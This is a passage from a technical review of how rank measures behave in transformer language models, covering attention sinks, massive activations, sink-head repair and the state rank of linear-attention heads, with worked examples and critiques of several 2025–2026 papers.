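|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 76% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 55% | 3,611 | 8% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 57% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

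Attention outputs have lower ranks and far more dead features. Within the residual stream, however, rank explains little of the variation in dead features. Layers 15 and 23 differ by less than 1% in effective rank, but layer 15 has nearly 90 times as many dead features, so something else must also affect the number.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the autoencoder's initialization. Wang and colleagues projected the initial features onto the 768 strongest directions of the attention output. With 32,768 features and 50 active at a time, the number of dead features fell from about 16,100 to 4, and the reconstruction error fell by 5%. The method worked less well in layer 7, where about 5,300 features stayed dead.

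With one million features, the share of dead features fell from 87% to below 1% when the new starting directions were combined with SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates only the features with a non-zero gradient. The new starting directions alone still left many features dead at this scale. The experiments show that matching the initial features to the data helps a great deal, but Wang and colleagues say they have not established how low rank and dead features are causally connected.

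### Why both studies can be right

Both studies include an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which makes the differences in method easy to compare:

| | Sanyal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Attention matrix A of one head | Attention output O of a whole layer |
| Rows | 100 tokens from one text | 10 million tokens from many texts |
| Average row | Kept | Subtracted |
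| Measure | 90% count | Effective rank |
| Result | About half of the heads near 1 | 57% to 65% of 4,096 in three layers |

All four differences tend to make the figure for O higher. For a head that reads mostly from the first token, the 90% count captures only that dominant pattern. The first token contributes nearly the same vector to the head's output at every position, and subtracting the average row removes most of that contribution. The weaker part that remains depends on the text, and its direction can change from one text to the next. Pooling millions of tokens therefore adds more directions, and summing the outputs of 32 heads adds still more. Effective rank then gives these weak directions considerable weight.

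Neither result shows that token representations have merged, and an effective rank of 2,500 is far above 1. The chart of A can help identify heads that attend to the same positions regardless of the token, while the rank of O indicates how much of the residual stream a layer can change.

Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* that the "attention outputs" of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model have only 0.1% to 0.5% of their maximum rank. The label is confusing because they measured the queries, keys and values, which a head computes before it mixes information between tokens. They used stable rank, which can be close to 1 even when hundreds of weaker directions are present. Stable rank cannot fall below 1, so 0.1% implies a maximum of roughly 1,000 or more. A single head in these models has only 128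 dimensions, so the figures must cover many heads at once.

### Depth profiles in other open models

Work from 2026 covers more open models, but rank does not follow a single pattern across depth. *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that the effective rank of token representations falls or stays low in the deeper layers of Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while the covariance between different tokens generally rises. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) instead finds the sharpest fall in rank in roughly the first three layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, where extreme values appear in a few dimensions.

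Both results seem to conflict with the residual stream figure of nearly 90% from Wang and colleagues. Their preprocessing could account for much of the gap. They subtract the average vector and discard unusually long vectors, which removes much of the similarity between tokens.

The weights can show the opposite trend. *CARE* (2026) describes a compression method that chooses how many directions of the key and value weights to keep in each layer, using activations on sample texts. In Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, the chosen ranks are low in early layers, grow through the middle and stay high in deep layers. They increase more for value weights than for key weights. These ranks provide no evidence that deep layers need fewer directions, but they are not directly comparable with an effective rank because they reflect how the method divides a limited budget between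 layers.

A chart with one point per layer also cannot show whether attention or the MLP caused a change. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) separates the two by measuring the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measures at the same three points in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer the paper calls the bottleneck, attention raised the stream's effective rank by 5.4% on average and the MLP lowered it by 6.6%. The signs were the same for both models on all three datasets.

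Attention outputs have lower rank than MLP outputs, but a contribution's effect on the rank of the residual stream depends on which directions it changes. If the stream has singular values of 10 and 1, its effective rank is 1.36. A contribution along only the weaker direction has a rank of 1, but if it raises that singular value to 3, the stream's effective rank rises to 1.72. A low-rank attention output can therefore raise the stream's effective rank, and a higher-rank MLP output can lower it by strengthening directions that already dominate.

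### Aligned tokens in GPT-2

*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* plots the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens in each of several layers of a GPT-2 Medium model trained on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. In every layer shown, the most common value was 1, even though the model had its usual skip connections and MLPs. Other pairs were much less similar, so the tokens were only partially aligned.

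The paper's fix carries a running average of the attention scores from one layer to the next. With this change, the peak at 1 disappeared and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 20.85 to 19.61. Removing the peak may not have caused the drop in perplexity, because the new design also changes the balance between attention and the skip connection.

Tokens can still differ when a plot shows their cosine similarity as about 1. For example, suppose two vectors share a component of length 20, and each also has a component of length 1 that is perpendicular to the shared component and to the other vector's. Their cosine similarity is 0.998, but a later layer that discards the shared component could still distinguish them easily. Repeating the plot after subtracting the average token would show how much of the similarity comes from a shared component.

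### Higher attention rank in the Integral Transformer

The *Integral Transformer* paper links higher attention rank to better performance. Its architecture splits each head's queries and keys into several shorter sets, computes attention scores for each set and averages them before the softmax. At 1.2 billion parameters, a model that used this attention in the upper half of its layers averaged 48.9% accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for a standard transformer.

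They then compared the models on 1,600 benchmark samples, using the median rank of the attention matrices in each of the last three layers. The new model had the higher median on 62% of samples in the last layer and on 93% in each of the two layers before it. These percentages show how often its rank was higher, but not by how much.

The higher rank may have a simpler explanation, because the formulas also make the attention scores smaller. Summing the dot products of the shorter queries and keys gives the dot product of the full-length ones, so averaging over S sets gives ordinary attention scores divided by an extra √S, apart from any difference in how position encoding acts on the shorter vectors. With the eight sets used in the main experiments, the same weights would produce scores 2.8 times smaller. Smaller scores make the softmax spread attention more evenly, which weakens sinks and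 can raise the rank of A. Training could undo this by enlarging the weights, but the paper's smaller models did spread their attention more widely than the standard transformer in most layers. Training a standard transformer with its scores divided by 2.8 would show how much of the gain in rank and accuracy comes from this rescaling.

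## Telling harmful collapse from attention sinks and massive activations

Low rank in a trained model can mean that token vectors have merged, that a head attends mostly to a sink, or that one token's vector is so long that it outweighs all the others. Merging destroys information, but sinks and long vectors don't necessarily do so. Many rank measures give almost the same value in all three cases.

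### A sink head over 100 tokens

Suppose that each token in a text of 100 tokens gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to itself. The first token can read only from itself, so its weight is 1. The attention matrix is 0.1 times the identity matrix, plus 0.9 in every row of the first column:

```
A = 0.1·I + 0.9·F        F = ones in the first column, zeros elsewhere

singular values:  9.01,  0.1 (98 times),  0.011
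```

The largest singular value accounts for 98.8% of the sum of squared singular values. The table compares this head with an unmasked head in which every token attends equally to all 100 tokens.

| | Sink head | Uniform averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank of A | 100 | 1 |
| 90% energy-threshold rank of A | 1 | 1 |
| Stable rank of A | 1.01 | 1 |
| Effective rank of A | 22 | 1 |
| Rows of the head output Z | Different | Identical |

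By the 90% count and the stable rank, the heads look alike, but their outputs are very different. For the sink head, multiplying A by the value vectors V gives

```
Z = 0.1·V + 0.9·(the first token's value vector, in every row)
```

If the first token's value vector is zero, Z is exactly 0.1·V, so it has the same effective rank as V and a tenth of its nuclear norm. Uniform averaging makes every row of Z the average value vector, which removes all differences between tokens.

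If the first token's value vector is not zero, it adds the same vector to every row of Z. Suppose the value vectors have length 1, are spread evenly over 64 dimensions and average to zero. Z then has a stable rank of 1.01 and an effective rank of 14. Subtracting the average row removes the shared vector and raises both measures to 64. For the uniform head, the same subtraction leaves a matrix of zeros.

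If every token gives at least 75% of its attention to the first token, the first column of A holds at least 90% of the sum of A's squared entries. The 90% count is therefore 1, wherever the rest of the attention goes.

### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit mixing, based on a bound on how much a small change to one token's input can alter another token's final vector. The bound adds up all the routes from one token to the other through the layers, and each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. If each head leaves 10% of its attention for ordinary tokens, a route with two hops between such tokens contributes at most 1%. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although a change to the input would alter them too.

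The bound grows with model size and text length, so sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Among models of about 120 million parameters, each trained on 5 billion tokens and differing only in context length, sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths. The models had similar validation losses.

They also counted strong sinks in Meta's Llama 3.1 models, using the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. A head qualified if it gave the first token more than 0.8 of its attention on average.

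| Model | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

Sanyal and colleagues found that half of Llama-3 8B's heads were near rank 1, which is close to the 46% above. By the 75% rule above, the two counts probably include many of the same heads.

To measure mixing directly in Google's Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. When they removed the beginning-of-sequence token, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother.

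But removing the marker can also break a model. In the paper's own small models trained with the marker always in first place, removing it cut the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma reacts similarly, the wider spread might be a symptom of general damage. Models trained without a marker in first place formed sinks on whatever token came first and reached a loss of 2.70, so the position seems to matter more than the marker.

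A gentler test changes only the attention weights, not the text. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention matrices in Llama-3 8B and three other models with uniform causal ones, and the average cosine similarity between tokens rose considerably. In their theory, the value and output weights can cancel this effect, but few heads met the condition that guarantees more uniform attention will make tokens less similar. About half met the condition that guarantees it will make them more similar. The experiment covers one attention step at a time and scales each head's contribution up to the size of the full token matrix, so it probably overstates the effect of a single head. It still supports the idea that sparse attention slows mixing.

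### A head that waits for apostrophes

One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. In the example Barbero and colleagues examined, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

On most texts, this head's attention matrix would be close to rank 1. Its output would be too, because only the rows after an apostrophe would be large, and every apostrophe has the same value vector in the first layer. Subtracting the average row would not change that. A head can therefore do a specific job even when both A and Z have low rank.

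Sanyal and colleagues anticipate the objection that their collapsed heads are ordinary sinks. They reply that, beyond the sink token, "no meaningful attention structure remains" and the other tokens receive nearly uniform attention. If they are right, these heads differ from the worked example because the remaining 0.1 of the attention would produce a weak running average of the text instead of a weak copy of each token.

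The evidence for the reply consists mainly of attention maps, some of which are averages over three 40-token texts. Averaging can hide content-dependent structure because the relevant tokens are in different places in each text. The 90% count cannot resolve the question, because it excludes everything outside the strongest directions.

A better test is to delete the first row and column of A for a single text, rescale each remaining row to sum to 1, and measure the rank again. The worked example becomes the identity matrix, with a 90% count of 90. Uniform attention to all earlier tokens would give a count of about 5.

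### Sinks and diagonal attention

A head can also avoid mixing tokens by letting each token attend only to itself, which makes A diagonal and gives it the highest possible rank. The rank of A is therefore weak evidence of whether a head is mixing tokens usefully or has failed.

Súkeník and colleagues found that 6% of heads in GPT-2 Medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B have at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal. The Llama figure is small partly because sinks are so common in that model. It still amounts to more than a tenth of the model's heads without a sink.

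A diagonal head adds a transformed copy of each token's own vector to the residual stream, much as an MLP would, whereas a sink head can add nothing. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the token vectors, attending fully to the first token is the only way for a head to output zero for some tokens while copying information for others. The proof assumes that the first token's value vector contributes nothing.

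They also explain why sinks are more common, and the explanation involves the nuclear norm. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared entries of the weights. For query and key weights, this amounts to a penalty on the nuclear norm of their product. If 100 token vectors are perpendicular and κ is the score margin needed for sharp attention, the costs are:

| Pattern | Singular values of the query-key product | Nuclear norm |
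|---|---|---|
| Sink | One of 10κ | 10κ |
| Diagonal | 100 of κ | 100κ |

A sink needs only one direction because every query has to match the same key, whereas the diagonal pattern needs a separate direction for each token. Real tokens are not perpendicular, and a diagonal head can reduce the MLP's work, so the comparison does not always favour the sink. But in single-layer blocks trained on a copying task, the requirements of the diagonal solution grew almost in proportion to text length beyond 100 tokens, while those of the sink hardly grew.

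### One long vector in the residual stream

Massive activations lower the rank of a different matrix, the residual stream. In many models, the entropy of its singular values falls sharply in the middle layers and recovers near the end. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces this dip to the norm of the first token's vector.

Let X be the matrix of residual stream vectors for one text. M is the squared length of the first token's vector, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The alignment α is the average squared cosine between the first vector and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. The largest singular value then satisfies

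```
σ₁²  ≥  M + αR
```

The squares of the rows' components along any unit vector sum to at most σ₁². Along the first token's direction, the first token contributes M to this sum and the other tokens contribute αR, which proves that σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The squared singular values sum to M + R. If the first token has 100 times the squared length of all the others together, its direction holds at least 100/101 (99%) of that sum, even when α is zero. In a text of 100 tokens, this requires a first vector about 100 times as long as a typical one. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the same ratio of lengths guarantees only 91%.

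Here is the 100-token case when all the vectors are perpendicular and the other 99 have equal lengths:

| Measure of X | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the strongest direction | 99% | 1% |
| Stable rank | 1.01 | 99 |
| Energy effective rank | 1.11 | 99 |
| Effective rank | 20 | 99 |

The other tokens are as different from one another as possible, but most measures of the full matrix suggest near-total collapse. The theorem describes the first token's length and doesn't show whether the others have merged.

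Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. When the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, entropy dropped and sinks appeared. Layer-to-layer changes in that vector's length correlated at −0.9 on average with changes in entropy, and at 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads one layer later. In the late layers, the other tokens' vectors grew, the gap in length shrank, and entropy rose again.

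They then tested causation in Llama-3 8B by removing only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token.

| | Normal model | MLP contribution removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 0.02 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Share of heads with a sink | 85–100% | 0% |
| Length of the first vector | At least 100 times the others | Within twice the others |

Removing the long vector therefore removed both the dip and the sinks in this model. How far the rank recovered is less clear, because the paper describes its entropy both as normalised and as measured in bits. An entropy of 0.5 would mean an energy effective rank of only 1.4 if measured in bits, but 10 for a 100-token text if normalised by the maximum entropy.

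The mechanism varies between models. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up massive activations in several stages, and removing one stage only partly restores the entropy. In Gemma 7B the first vector is long from the start, and the difference in length grows because the other vectors shrink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note cases where sinks persisted after the entropy recovered, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that either effect can exist without the other.

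Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the dip as a phase in which the model compresses its representations and discards redundant information. Their bound does not require such a phase, since one long vector is enough to produce the dip. In their tests, simple classifiers trained on a layer's token vectors worked best at 25% to 75% of the model's depth, where the dip is deepest. The token vectors there still carry a lot of information, which would be hard to explain if they had merged.

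### Why the dip need not reach the head outputs

Most current models normalise each token's vector before attention, so the first token's vector is about as long as any other when it enters a head. In the 100-token example, its guaranteed share of the sum of squares falls from 99% to 1%. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also notes that very long residual vectors have a limited direct role in what attention computes in such models.

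The direction of the long vector still matters, however. A few very large entries dominate it, so normalisation shrinks all its other entries towards zero. Sun and colleagues show that normalisation therefore gives every token with massive activations nearly the same sparse vector. In Llama 2 7B, these tokens' vectors differ before the layer that creates the massive activations and point in almost identical directions after it. Heads can then use a key that barely changes from text to text.

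Súkeník and colleagues found that in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, the first token's normalised vector had a negative cosine with every other token's in their sample. A head can therefore separate the first token from the rest along a single direction, which makes its key easy to single out.

The long vector can bring both the residual stream and A close to rank 1, but Z can keep the full spread of the other value vectors if the first token's value vector is small.

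### The layer where massive activations begin

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that massive activations arise abruptly in one layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, and then persist through the skip connections. In that layer, the normalisation step before the MLP amplifies the first token more than the others, and the MLP then enlarges it by a factor of hundreds. Strong sinks are visible in layer 8. Qwen3-4B has no start marker, so the first token varies with the text, but after layer 7 its vector points in nearly the same direction for different inputs.

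Averaging by attention should make tokens more alike over several layers, whereas a massive activation can make the rank of the residual stream drop sharply in a single layer. If the drop disappears when the first token is excluded, the norm of that token's vector almost certainly caused it.

Shi and colleagues also weakened the sink by setting part of the first token's input to attention to zero in the layers after the massive activation begins. They chose the dimensions that normalisation amplifies most. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks for a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B.

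| Share of dimensions set to zero | Applied after fine-tuning | Applied during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – |
| 10% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| 70% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| 100% | 37.9% | 62.2% |

Partially weakening the sinks improved results by about half a percentage point, which is weak evidence that they are too strong. Removing the first token's input entirely hurt performance by far more than that, which shows that the trained model depends on it. Most of the loss disappeared when the model could adapt during fine-tuning, so much of this dependence seems to be learned and replaceable.

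### Removing and repairing sink heads

Many individual sink heads are unimportant, even though the sink as a whole is important. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing heads with strong sinks hardly changed the accuracy of Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. This is consistent with those heads adding almost nothing to the residual stream. However, heads like the apostrophe head may still matter on text that such a test seldom contains.

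*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compared several scores for detecting inactive heads and found that the average size of a head's output worked best in most models, better than the strength of its attention sink. On average, more than 12% of heads could be set to zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. A score based on attention to the first token would have identified fewer than 5% of heads.

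In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) argues that sink heads are wasted capacity that training can recover. Schallon classed a head as collapsed if the first token received more than half of its attention. Across four sizes of BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models, 31% to 44% of heads met this criterion, mostly those in the upper half of each layer's head numbering.

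Schallon attributes the collapse to ALiBi, BLOOM's method for encoding position, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, at a different rate for each head. The paper claims that the collapsed heads have the steepest penalties, but its table shows the reverse. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.7 for head 0 and 0.39 for head 15. A penalty of 70.7 leaves a first token that far away with almost no attention, so it is more plausible that weak penalties leave heads free to form a sink.

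The repair gives collapsed heads new random query, key and value weights and sets their output weights to zero, so they initially contribute nothing. Training then updates only these heads. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the number of healthy heads rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Training the collapsed heads without new random weights repaired none of them.

Whether the model improved depends on the text. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on 12 varied prompts and on held-out pages from C4, a collection of web text. The model trained on a specialised corpus had two rounds of repair, and the one trained on C4 had one.

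| Model | Varied prompts | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.45 | 32.42 |
| Repaired with the specialised corpus | 28.76 | 74.11 |
| Repaired with C4 | 29.59 | 29.30 |

Each repaired model got worse on the varied prompts and improved only on the kind of text used for the repair. That improvement could come from extra training on C4 rather than from the revived heads. Also giving new weights to 14 healthy heads lowered perplexity on training text further, which suggests that the benefit is not specific to collapsed heads. "Healthy" here means only that a head attends less to the first token, which a head with random weights would usually do. Schallon shows that sinks are reversible in one model, but not that removing them improves the model in general.

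### A checklist for low rank readings

These five checks separate most harmless cases from real collapse:

1. **Recompute without the first token.** For the residual stream, delete the first row and any other row that is far longer than the rest, since some models have several massive activations. For A, delete the first row and column and rescale the remaining rows. A large rise in rank points to a long vector or a sink.
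2. **Centre the matrix.** Subtract the average row from Z to remove what the sink adds to every row. Compare the size of what remains with that of the centred value vectors. In the worked example it is a tenth, and under uniform averaging without a mask it is zero.
3. **Compare A with Z.** A low rank in A with a high rank in the centred Z suggests a sink head that still passes on differences between tokens. A low rank in both fits averaging, but also a specialised head that responds to one kind of token.
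4. **Check the output size.** Compare the length of the projected head output with that of the layer's whole attention output, token by token. An average close to zero suggests an inactive head, whatever its rank. A few large rows among many small ones suggest a head that is active only in certain contexts.
5. **Ablate the head.** Remove its output and measure the change in loss, including on texts that produced its largest outputs. A sink with a non-zero value vector adds a constant that later layers may rely on, so a rise in loss does not by itself show that the head was carrying information about the text.

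## Tracking rank over decoding steps

During decoding, a language model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again. The matrix being measured usually grows with the text, and that alone changes its rank. A change in a head's rank between steps therefore may not mean that the head is behaving differently.

### Building a matrix from generated tokens

In ordinary softmax attention, the model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens and computes attention only for the newest token, so each head produces one output vector per step. Because a single non-zero vector always has rank 1, tracking rank over decoding requires stacking the vectors from several steps as rows of a matrix. The matrix can be cumulative, with a row for every step so far, or use a sliding window of the last w steps.

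The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the row for step 50 stays the same however the text continues. A researcher can therefore save the finished text, run the model over it once and take the first t rows of Z for each t. Apart from rounding, these are the vectors that the head produced during generation.

A program can also update the curve during generation, using the small Gram matrix:

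```
G = d × d matrix of zeros
for each step t:
    z = the head's output at the newest token, in 64-bit numbers
    G = G + transpose(z) * z
    if using a window and t > w:
        G = G - transpose(z_old) * z_old    # z_old is the row from step t - w
    s = square roots of the eigenvalues of G, largest first
```

A long prompt can hide changes in the rank of a cumulative matrix during decoding. After a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the first ten generated tokens make up only about 1% of the rows. Leaving out the prompt avoids this, but the first few rank values are then low because the matrix has few rows.

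### What a new row does to each measure

The table continues the "cats chase mice" example with a fourth token whose output is the same as that of "cats":

| Step | New row of Z | Algebraic rank | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 6.32 | 1.80 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 2 | 7.21 | 1.89 |
| 4 | (4, 0) | 2 | 8.79 | 1.84 |

Algebraic rank rises by 1 if the new row is linearly independent of the earlier rows, and otherwise stays the same. No singular value can fall, because adding a row doesn't shrink the matrix along any direction. The nuclear norm, which is their sum, therefore cannot fall either, and it rises by at most the length of the new row. Effective rank can rise or fall because it depends on how evenly the singular values are spread. It fell at step 4 because the new row mainly strengthened the direction that was already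 strongest.

These rules still hold after subtracting the average row, even though the average changes at every step. But a sliding window also drops a row, so its nuclear norm can fall, and its algebraic rank can rise by 1, fall by 1 or stay the same.

### Baselines for a rising curve

The effective rank of a matrix of random numbers also rises as rows are added. With a head dimension of 64, it climbs from about 15 after 16 rows to 59 after 128, so a steep rise that levels off is not a finding by itself.

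The attention matrix A has the same problem, because the stable rank that Li and Yao derived for uniform causal attention also rises with text length.

A token's position can affect the result even when the number of rows is fixed. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) measured the entropy of Llama 3.2-1B's hidden states at positions 1 to 1,024, using 262,144 sentences. The entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, at later positions in deeper layers. A good baseline should therefore match the number of rows and their positions, for example by using other texts of the same length run through the model.

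Another baseline uses the same rows in random order. Every shuffled curve ends at the same value as the real one, so any earlier difference comes from the order of the steps. Sliding windows keep the number of rows constant, but neighbouring windows overlap almost completely. Two windows of 256 steps share rows unless they start at least 256 steps apart, so a smooth curve is weak evidence of stability.

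No published study appears to track the effective rank of softmax heads' outputs from one generated token to the next. Wang and colleagues pooled tokens regardless of decoding step, and Tokui and colleagues measured fixed-length prompts rather than generated text. The most detailed evidence comes from linear attention, where every head maintains a matrix as part of its normal operation.

### Linear attention and the delta rule

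The cache in softmax attention grows with every token. Linear attention avoids this by dropping the softmax. The head's output for a query q is then the sum of all earlier values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with q. Multiplying q by a single matrix S gives the same result, so the head needs to keep only S, its state matrix:

```
S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ          output = S_t q_t
```

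The state works as a memory. If the stored keys have length 1 and are perpendicular, multiplying S by a key returns the value stored under it. When two tokens have the same key, however, their values add up. DeltaNet, a widely used form of linear attention, corrects this with the delta rule:

```
S_t = S_{t-1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t-1} k_t) k_tᵀ
```

The head looks up the value currently stored under the new key, compares it with the new value, and writes a fraction β of the difference. Suppose the key (1, 0) currently returns (3, 1), and a new token has the same key but the value (0, 2):

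```
before:  3  0      addition:  3  0      delta rule, β = 1:  0  0
         1  0                 3  0                          2  0
```

Under addition, the key returns (3, 3) and the nuclear norm rises from 3.16 to 4.24. Under the delta rule, the key returns (0, 2) and the nuclear norm falls from 3.16 to 2. A state's nuclear norm can therefore fall, unlike that of a matrix that only gains rows.

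Each delta-rule update can remove at most one direction, so clearing a 128-dimensional state takes 128 tokens. *DeltaProduct* (2025) reduces this to about 43 by making three updates per token. Gated DeltaNet instead multiplies the old state by a decay factor α, which depends on the current token. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) notes that this lets a head clear its state quickly. Decay shrinks all singular values by the same factor, so it lowers the nuclear norm but does not change effective rank until the head writes something new.

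The algebraic rank of a d × d state after t tokens is at most t or d, whichever is smaller:

1. The state starts as a matrix of zeros, which has rank 0.
2. Each update multiplies the old state by a number (1 if there is no decay) and adds the product of a column vector and a row vector. Multiplication by a number cannot raise the rank, and the added matrix has rank 1 at most.
3. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so each token raises the rank by no more than 1. After t tokens, the rank is at most t.
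4. A d × d matrix cannot have a rank above d.

The count t includes the prompt. With a head dimension of 128, a 128-token prompt already raises the limit to 128, so the step count no longer restricts the rank during generation. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) gives a tighter limit. The rank of the state cannot exceed the number of independent directions in either the keys or the values written so far, so if a head's keys span five directions, its state has rank at most 5.

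### Two groups of heads in Qwen3-Next

*State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks these states in Qwen3-Next, whose 48 layers combine gated linear attention with softmax attention. At each step, it counts the singular values larger than 0.0001 times the largest one. The paper calls this count the effective rank, but it is a tolerance rank.

The heads split into two groups of about equal size. In one group, the rank climbed quickly to the limit of 128, while in the other it fluctuated near the bottom of the scale. Heads from both groups appeared to be scattered at random across the linear-attention layers.

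A head with a tolerance rank of 128 may still use some directions far more than others. If one singular value is 1 and the other 127 are 0.0002, the tolerance rank is 128, but the effective rank is 1.27 and the stable rank is 1.00. Nazari and Rusch measure rank utilisation, the stable rank divided by the head dimension, and report that the states of trained linear-attention models concentrate in few directions. Many of the high-rank heads in Qwen3-Next could be just as concentrated without it showing in their tolerance rank.

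Decay could produce the two groups by itself. Suppose every token brings a new perpendicular key and value, all of length 1, and the head multiplies its state by a constant α at each step. The singular values are then 1, α, α² and so on, and the tolerance rank depends only on α:

| Decay factor α | Tolerance rank at 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 88 |
| 0.95 | 128 |

A head might therefore have low rank because it forgets quickly, however varied its input. Sun and colleagues do not compare the groups' decay factors. They suggest that the split comes from the singular values of the key and value weights, but do not test this.

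### Stability over time and across texts

Sun and colleagues report that heads stay in the same group during decoding. They compared the ranks of all heads in a layer at one step with their ranks at a much later step, for example step 128 with step 2,048. The Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the heads, was above 0.90 in most layers. Cosine similarity was above 0.97 for the ranks in the layers they plot, and typically above 0.98 for the nuclear norms.

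Cosine similarity is weak evidence here because lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine. Suppose 16 heads stay at rank 128 while 16 others rise from rank 2 to rank 10. The cosine between the two lists of ranks is 0.998, even though half the heads changed fivefold. If nuclear norms were spread evenly between 80 and 120, the expected cosine would be about 0.99 even if the heads swapped values at random.

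The Spearman correlation is more convincing, since a random reordering would give about 0. If 32 heads stayed in their groups but were randomly ordered within them, the correlation would be about 0.75. A value above 0.90 suggests that some of the order within groups also persists. But most of the early growth may already be over in a comparison that starts at step 128.

The heads also fell into the same groups on Wikipedia text, code and mathematical papers, although the paper gives no figure for the agreement. Lee's counts for softmax heads also varied little between books, so stability across texts is not limited to linear attention.

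### Two stability theorems

Sun and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the stability. It assumes that no head's rank ever falls. It then states that if the cosine between the rank lists of two successive steps is at least 1 − ε, the cosine at the next step is also at least 1 − ε. Two heads are enough to refute it:

| Step | Ranks of the two heads | Cosine with the previous step |
|---|---|---|
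| 1 | (1, 1) | – |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 0.949 |

With ε = 0.01, the condition holds at step 2 but the conclusion fails at step 3. Actual states can have these ranks, for example, when both heads store something at the first token and reuse the same key at the second, and only the first head receives an independent key and value at the third.

The proof in the appendix has two errors. One step relies on a lemma that once a head's rank stops growing, it never resumes. The argument for this lemma shows only that growth must eventually end, which still allows pauses. Another step assumes that because the cosine is at least 1 − ε, a second lower bound on the cosine must also be at least 1 − ε, which does not follow. In the sequence of ranks (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2), no rank resumes growing after a pause, but the cosine still falls from 1 to 0.981.

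A weaker claim is true for algebraic rank. Each token raises a head's rank by at most 1, so if half of 32 heads are already at rank 128 and no rank falls, the cosine between the rank vectors at successive steps is at least 0.992. Tolerance rank is less predictable. If one singular value is more than 10,000 times as large as 127 equal ones, an update that removes the large value raises the tolerance rank from 1 to 127.

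In the second theorem, each token changes the nuclear norms by a limited amount, so the list of norms should change direction less and less as the norms grow. The proof assumes that the head only adds to its state, but heads in Qwen3-Next also shrink theirs. Under steady decay, the norms level off and the relative effect of each new token does not approach zero.

Both theorems compare only successive steps, and small changes between steps can add up. A cosine of 0.9999 corresponds to a turn of 0.8°, and about 110 such turns in the same direction make 90°. The theorems therefore do not explain the stability that Sun and colleagues measured between distant steps, though that stability may well be real.

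### Repeated text

Sun and colleagues gave the model two looping texts, one made of rare characters and one of common numbers. The ranks stayed well below 128, the limit they usually climbed to, and rose and fell in time with the loop.

The limit set by the keys probably explains this. A loop of five tokens has only about five different keys if context changes them little, so new writes stay within about five directions. Earlier content decays, and at α = 0.95 whatever the head doesn't refresh falls below the 0.0001 cutoff in about 180 tokens. The state then repeats with the loop, which would make the rank oscillate.

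In softmax attention, the effect of a loop depends on how the researcher builds the matrix. Suppose the first 100 outputs of a head are perpendicular and have length 1, and the text then repeats five of those tokens for another 400 steps, with the same outputs each time:

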